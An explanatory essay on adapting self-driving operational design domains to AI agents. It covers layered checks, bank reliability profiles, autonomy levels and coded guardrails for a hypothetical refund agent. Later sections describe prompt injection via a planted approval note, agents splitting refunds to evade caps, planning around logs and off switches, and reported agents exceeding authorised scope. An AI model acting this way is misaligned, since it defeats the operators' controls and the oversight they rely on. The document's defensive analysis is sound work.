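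The main reply to Drexler is that markets favour broader agents. Carlsmith expects people to want AI systems that can run companies, manage experiments and pursue other long-term objectives. One assistant that handles e-mail, scheduling and travel is easier to use than three that need coordinating. A factory owner may prefer a flexible robot to one that becomes useless when the product changes. It may also be cheapest to build specialised systems by training a general model first and then adapting it, as Waymo did with Gemini.

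Separate services can also form an agent when combined. In Carlsmith's example, one system proposes business plans, a second predicts their earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue the company's long-term profits, even if none of them does so alone. Humans could approve each step, although competitors that skipped these approvals might work faster.

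Carlsmith quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who uses driving to illustrate the demand for agents. Branwen argues that people want to reach their destination without having to drive, rather than get good directions from Google Maps. Robotaxis show that he was right about the demand for autonomy, but also that this demand is separate from demand for a broad range of abilities. Passengers gain a lot from a car that drives itself and very little if it also has unrelated abilities, such as military planning.

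Drexler's model therefore seems most likely to hold where customers want one well-defined result and extra abilities add cost or risk. It is less convincing for office work, where tasks change from day to day and connecting another software tool costs little.

Even a robotaxi company might have reasons to use a single planner to dispatch cars, set fares, buy electricity and decide when to replace vehicles. That planner would need to pursue objectives over months and control some money, and it would account for the earnings the fleet loses when cars are taken out of service. It would therefore meet several of the conditions for seeking power that each car lacks, even if the cars drove exactly as they do now.

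## Operational design domains for general AI agents

A general AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out many kinds of task. It might search the web, edit files, send messages or make payments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that self-driving cars and chess engines also run in agentic loops, but that agents built on language models, unlike these systems, are general-purpose.

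A robotaxi developer starts with one task and works out the conditions in which the car can perform it. A general agent has no single task, so most proposals for giving such agents an operational design domain begin by choosing one.

### Why a general model needs a stated use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can properly assess a general model without a defined operating envelope, because the model has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Khlaaf wants AI assessors to work like aviation authorities, which certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

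She also separates safety from alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human values. She treats alignment as a requirement for what the system should do. Safety concerns harm to others, which a system can cause even when it does what its makers intended. For example, a car may move into the correct lane for a turn and force a cyclist to brake hard. A well-aligned model would therefore still need a risk assessment for each use.

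Khlaaf's version of the operational design domain has five categories.

- **Application or domain** is the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- **Users and agents** include the people who use the system, the people it makes judgements about, those whose data trained it, and staff who check its work.
- **Vector** is the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the source code or an interface.
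- **Protected characteristics** include age, race, disability and religion.
- **Assets** are things the organisation has to protect, such as data, money and computing power.

An assessor works through combinations of these categories and records the hazards. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns software that classifies skin cancer. The hazard is training data that does not adequately represent some groups, and the trigger is using the software on a patient whose skin is not white. The software might then miss a cancer or call it benign. The entry lists human health as the application, the end user as the person involved, training data as the vector, race as the characteristic and data as the asset. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, where 2 means critical severity and B means probable. After the developer adds a remedy, the assessor rates the hazard again.

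This entry describes a hazard but sets no limit on the software's use. A hospital could set one by using the software only for skin tones on which it has tested well. But that would deny the service to patients already underrepresented in the training data, so collecting better data would be fairer. Excluding snow from a robotaxi's domain raises no comparable problem.

Khlaaf's categories also lack one for the actions a system may take. This matters little for software that only labels images, but an agent's actions are its main source of risk. She leaves estimating likelihood to future research, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns.

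### Checking the domain while the agent works

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose checking an agent at three stages, because different information becomes available at each. Their example is a care-home robot directed by a language model. A caregiver tells it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and leave them alone during rest periods.

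1. The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that omits the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
2. The operational layer uses sensor data to determine whether the robot is inside its domain. Staff are carrying out a clinical procedure in room 15, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to room 12 is dim, so it permits the trip at a limited speed.
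3. The functional layer controls the robot as it moves. It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor and limits the force of its arm.

Bensalem and colleagues define the domain as a certified subset of the world states the agent could reach. They describe these states by physical layout, sensing, context such as the time of day, permissions, and social norms such as privacy. Within the domain, the operational layer sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. An agent can therefore lose some freedom as conditions worsen, before it has to stop.

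If the robot is outside its domain, a fallback restricts the plan, gives control to a person or brings the robot to a minimal risk condition.

A contract connects each layer to the next. The user layer guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms, and the operational layer relies on this guarantee. The operational layer in turn guarantees that the robot stays inside its domain, which the functional layer relies on. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all of them hold is at least

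*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If each of the three layers has a 99% guarantee, the combined guarantee is 97%, so up to 30 tasks in 1,000 would break at least one guarantee. If all three layers failed on the same tasks, only ten would. Shared errors reduce the total here because each layer guards against a different problem. Shared errors are harmful when one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes, as Waymo's path checker is.

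These probabilities are hard to measure because a language model may produce different plans from the same instruction, each step depends on earlier ones, and a new model needs new measurements. The operational layer also relies on an estimate of the world. If the robot fails to detect the procedure in room 15, the layer will approve the visit, much as Waymo's cars entered lanes they had not recognised as closed.

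Bensalem and colleagues claim that no design with fewer stages is sufficient. Their argument is mainly theoretical, and they present no test of a complete system. They cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, but they accept that such results are consistent with their argument and do not prove it.

### Reliability profiles for financial agents

A bank's software agent has no body, so its domain has to limit what it does with records and money. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document in which a bank claims that a particular agent works reliably within stated limits. They borrow the operational design domain from driving, but consider it insufficient by itself because agents can do much more than carry passengers between two points. Their profile has four parts:

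- an autonomy tier, from T0 for an agent that can only read or suggest to T4 for one that acts without approval at the time;
- an operational design domain, which covers the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure;
- lists of permitted and prohibited actions, chosen from 12 classes that range from reading a file to moving funds and creating other agents;
- a control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent, such as restricted credentials, spending caps and staff approval.

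In one example, an agent investigates alerts about possible money laundering at a retail bank. It may read case files, query transactions, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it must not close a case, freeze an account, contact the customer or file a report with the authorities. Its domain covers rapid movement of funds and structuring (splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold), but excludes terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. The profile expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools, controls or types of case change materially.

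Hsu and colleagues order their action classes largely by how hard each action is to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, explain that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorises it. A manager's approval does not make a payment easier to recover. Ordering actions by reversibility would be less useful for a robotaxi, because even an ordinary manoeuvre such as pulling over can cause irreversible harm.

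A profile applies to one deployment, not to a model or product. The same agent poses much less risk in a test environment with read-only access than in a live system where it can change records. The bank can assert that the profile is accurate, run its own tests, or have an independent assessor test the agent.

Staff approval needs testing too. At tier T2, a person must approve every material action. If the logs show staff approving everything at a glance, Hsu and colleagues would move the agent to T3, regardless of its settings. They suggest occasionally showing reviewers an incorrect proposal and blocking it before it can take effect. Inattentive reviewers are like inattentive Tesla drivers, except that a bank can test its reviewers without endangering anyone.

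The number of agents may be a bigger obstacle. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues propose giving such a platform its own profile, with a ceiling on what any agent built there can do. One agent that exceeded the ceiling would disprove the profile and void those of all the other agents. This is a sensible approach to shared software, but adversarial testing of so many agents remains unsolved. The whole proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet tried it on real deployments.

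### Autonomy levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does at each. It illustrates the levels with an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent helps on request |
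| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only watch it or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues' levels do not correspond to SAE International's. SAE's Level 5 removes the limits of the domain, while Feng and colleagues' level 5 removes the user's involvement from a task that may still be very narrow. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from agency, which depends on what the agent can do. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

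Safin and Balta agree that these are separate dimensions but argue that developers have to set them together. An agent that works without supervision has nobody to correct its mistakes, so it should have less power to make serious ones. They consider an unsupervised agent reasonable if it only reads new legislation and posts summaries, but much harder to justify if it files contracts.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate for its particular model, tools and environment. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate.

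Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which causes a difficulty in customer service. The user of a refund agent is the customer, and asking customers to approve their own refunds protects nobody, so an employee has to approve them. A certificate for such an agent would need to specify whose approval counts.

### A domain for a refund agent

An imaginary online shop sells household goods and wants an agent to handle refunds. It could write the following domain.

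- Task: refunds for items bought on the shop's own website.
- Customers: people logged in to their own accounts and writing in English.
- Orders: delivered within the past 30 days.
- Data: the customer's orders, delivery records, messages and photographs, and the shop's refund policy.
- Tools: look up an order, create or cancel a pending refund to the original payment method, message the customer, and pass the case to staff.
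- Amounts: up to $50 per order without approval, and up to $200 with approval from staff.
- Total: no more than $5,000 in refunds a day across all customers.
- Excluded: injuries, legal threats, suspected fraud and everything else not listed.

The $50 threshold comes from an example in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). The shop excludes everything not listed, which reverses ISO's permissive default for places. The shop can use a strict default because an unusual request takes only a few minutes of an employee's time.

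To detect a domain exit, the shop uses ordinary code that runs outside the language model. Before each tool call, it takes the customer's identity from the login, checks the delivery date, and adds the proposed refund to any earlier ones for the same order. It refuses the call if the result exceeds a limit. Code can't reliably recognise an injury or a legal threat in a customer's message, so a separate language model checks for those.

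When the agent leaves its domain, it stops issuing refunds, cancels any doubtful pending ones, saves the record and passes the case to staff. It also tells the customer when to expect a reply. Refunds stay pending for an hour before the shop pays them, which gives staff time to intervene.

Stopping can still leave a refund unresolved. If the payment system doesn't respond, the agent may not know whether the refund went through, and trying again could pay the customer twice. The shop therefore gives each refund a unique number so the payment system can ignore repeats. In the safe stopping state, no payment is in doubt and an employee is responsible for the case.

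Four requests show how the domain works.

A $32 kettle arrived cracked last week. The request is within every limit, so the agent creates a refund.

A customer asks for a $120 refund for three broken lamps from the same order. The agent tries to create three refunds of $40. The code allows the first but refuses the second, because it would bring the order's total refunds to $80, which is over the limit, and the case goes to staff. The same limit applied to each refund instead of each order would have allowed all three.

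A photograph of a broken plate includes a note telling the agent that a manager has approved $500. The language model may treat the note as genuine, but the code checks the shop's own records for the approval, finds none and blocks the payment.

Suppose a customer asks for a $30 refund because a heater burned her hand. The amount, date and account all pass the coded checks, but injuries are outside the agent's operational domain. If the second language model misses the burn, the agent will pay the refund and close the case, and the shop may not learn that it is selling a dangerous heater. An automated car has the same weakness when it fails to recognise a closed lane.

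The shop can reduce that risk by accepting more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 daily requests are outside the domain for reasons that only the second model can detect. If the model catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, staff receive 19 necessary referrals and about 29 unnecessary ones, and one case is missed. The shop could make the model more sensitive and pay for the extra staff time. A robotaxi developer has less room to do this because every unnecessary stop in traffic creates a new danger.

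### What happens when rules are only in the prompt

*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes giving a general model facts, manuals and records of past successes from a "designed domain", and adding a separate stage to verify and approve actions. The documents may make an agent more likely to stay within its limits, but they cannot stop it from crossing one. A shop using such an agent could save effort by putting every limit in the agent's instructions instead, but it would then be trusting the model to follow them.

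Hong and colleagues tested how much difference enforcement makes, using symbolic guardrails. These are explicit rules that ordinary software can check, such as a rule that customers can cancel only their own tickets. Many developers instead use a second language model to judge an agent's actions, which can reduce violations but cannot guarantee that a particular action will never happen.

The researchers began with the rules for an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that software could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Simple checks were enough for 95% of those. The enforceable share was 94% for the car assistant but only 60% for the medical records assistant, whose rules a language model had written.

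The remaining requirements depended on tone, accurate statements, the order of a conversation or common sense. For example, one rule allowed the airline's agent to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asked for it, and software can't easily determine what counts as asking.

Hong and colleagues then ran the agents with the complete rules in their instructions, with and without guardrails. The table shows the share of tasks in which an agent broke an enforceable rule without guardrails, and the share of tasks it completed with and without them.

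| Test | Model | Broke a rule without guardrails | Completed without guardrails | Completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With guardrails, violations fell to zero in every test, which follows from the design because the same checks both detected and blocked them. The result does not cover rules that software could not enforce or that the researchers left out. The guardrails also depend on accurate inputs. In the airline test, the agent itself supplies the customer ID that the software compares with the ticket, so a wrong ID could defeat the check.

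The completion rates are more informative, because guardrails could have made the agents less useful. Completion rates improved in both tests, although only the car assistant's improvement was statistically significant and the airline agent's could have been chance. Based on the test records, Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent can learn from an error message why an action failed and try a permitted alternative.

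Narrower tools also seemed to reduce rule-breaking before the researchers added any guardrails. With the medical benchmark's original tools, which let the agent write its own database requests, the agent broke rules in 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of manipulative ones. With eight specific tools instead, it broke rules in 23% and 62%, though it also completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models by late 2026, and newer ones probably break fewer rules. But even at a violation rate of 1%, a shop that processes 1,000 refunds a day would have ten violations daily. If a few lines of code can prevent a violation, there is little reason to rely on the model to avoid it.

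### Comparing the three systems

The refund agent has a narrow task. The last column of this table describes a general agent that can browse the web and run commands on a computer.

| Question | Robotaxi | Refund agent | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone list the conditions? | Mostly | Mostly | Only for a particular job |
| Can the system detect an exit? | Map limits yes, road closures unreliably | Amounts yes, meaning unreliably | Often not |
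| Is stopping safe? | It depends on the place | Usually | It depends on the unfinished work |
| What can it do? | Drive and contact staff | Use a few tools | Almost anything the computer allows |
| Do its inputs contain hostile instructions? | Rarely | Sometimes | Often possible |
| What measures exposure? | Miles | Refunds and dollars | Nothing comparable |
| Who can withdraw permission? | The company and regulators | The shop | Whoever controls its access |

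The biggest difference between driving systems and language model agents is that outsiders can give the agents hostile instructions. People can deceive a robotaxi by moving traffic cones, but they can't give it a new job that way. A language model receives both instructions and information as text, so a customer's message or a web page can contain commands that the model treats as its owner's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which attacks on agents succeeded more than 84% of the time. A general agent that reads web pages takes in text from many more strangers than the refund agent does.

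Measuring exposure is easy for the refund agent. To show with 95% confidence that it makes fewer than one unauthorised refund in 10,000, the shop needs about 30,000 refunds (10,000 × ln 20) with none unauthorised. At 1,000 refunds a day, that takes a month. The calculation holds only if future requests resemble past ones. If a customer discovers a weakness and shares it online, thousands of people may use it the next day.

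For a general agent, the number of mistakes per thousand tool calls is a poor measure of harm, because one call may read a calendar and the next may delete a database. Good performance on one task also may not carry over to another, because agents' abilities are uneven. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes their capability profile as "jagged" compared with that of humans.

Withdrawing permission is technically easier for an agent than for a fleet of cars. The shop can cancel the refund agent's credentials in seconds without leaving a vehicle in the road. But no public authority oversees agents as the California DMV oversees driverless cars. In April 2026, American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk, according to Hsu and colleagues, and referred banks to their broader risk practices. Autonomy certificates would give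 outsiders more information, but losing one would stop an agent only if a law or customer required the certificate.

### When an agent understands the limit

Better perception can help a car that fails to detect a limit, such as a closed lane. But an agent can have a limit written in its instructions, describe it correctly when asked, and still cross it. Hong and colleagues' agents had all the rules in their prompts, and the results don't show why they broke them. The agents may have overlooked a rule, misunderstood it, or given more weight to the customer's request.

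An agent can also reason about how to get around a limit. If the shop rewards it for satisfied customers and caps each refund at $50, it could split a $120 refund into three, and it need not want power to find that plan. An agent with strategic awareness could also plan around its logs, its supervisors and its off switch. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

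The same ability can make an agent safer. A car with no rule for smoke may keep driving, but an agent can recognise that a burned hand matters even if nobody listed injuries. It can also ask what an unclear limit means. Developers should want agents to use their understanding this way but cannot rely on it when an action would do serious harm.

If an error message states that refunds on an order may not exceed $50, a cooperative agent will contact staff, but an evasive one will use the message to work out what to try next. The shop should therefore record refused attempts and suspend an agent that keeps making them. Similarly, in Hsu and colleagues' approach, a coding agent fails its assessment for even attempting a catastrophic action during testing.

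In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had acted beyond their authorised scope during evaluations and gained access to other organisations' systems. These incidents show that stating a capable agent's scope is not enough to keep the agent inside it, though they do not establish that the agents sought power for its own sake.

### How far the idea transfers

For an agent with a narrow task, an operational design domain may work better than it does for a car. The refund agent's most important limits are exact values in a database, so the shop can check them without cameras or judgement. The shop can block a payment, delay it for an hour, or refer it to a person for review. Even if someone completely fools the language model, the daily cap limits the shop's refund losses to $5,000 that day. No setting in a robotaxi limits the harm from a single mistake so firmly.

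The case against applying operational design domains to general agents is that these advantages come from having a narrow task, which a general agent lacks. A domain that includes a web browser and a command line permits almost everything a computer can do, but if the developer removes them, the agent loses much of what made it general. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents set out verifiable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, while five of the 25 for domain-specific agents did.

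Agents can also combine permitted actions into a prohibited one. Hsu and colleagues describe a group in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Each agent could stay within its own limits while the group did something none of them was permitted to do alone. A domain for the group would have to cover the messages and credentials that pass between them.

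A possible compromise is to give a general agent a temporary domain for each job. If a user asks it to book a train, it might have access to one travel site and up to $100 for one hour. The model would keep its broad knowledge but could use only the tools for that booking, much like a vision-language model connected only to a car's driving controls.

Someone still has to write each temporary domain. Hong and colleagues point out that asking users to write precise rules for every task is impractical, while asking a model to write them brings back the unreliability the rules were meant to remove. Companies can prepare domains in advance for common jobs, as the shop did for refunds. For an unusual request, the user must either wait for a person to set the limits or trust the agent to set its own.
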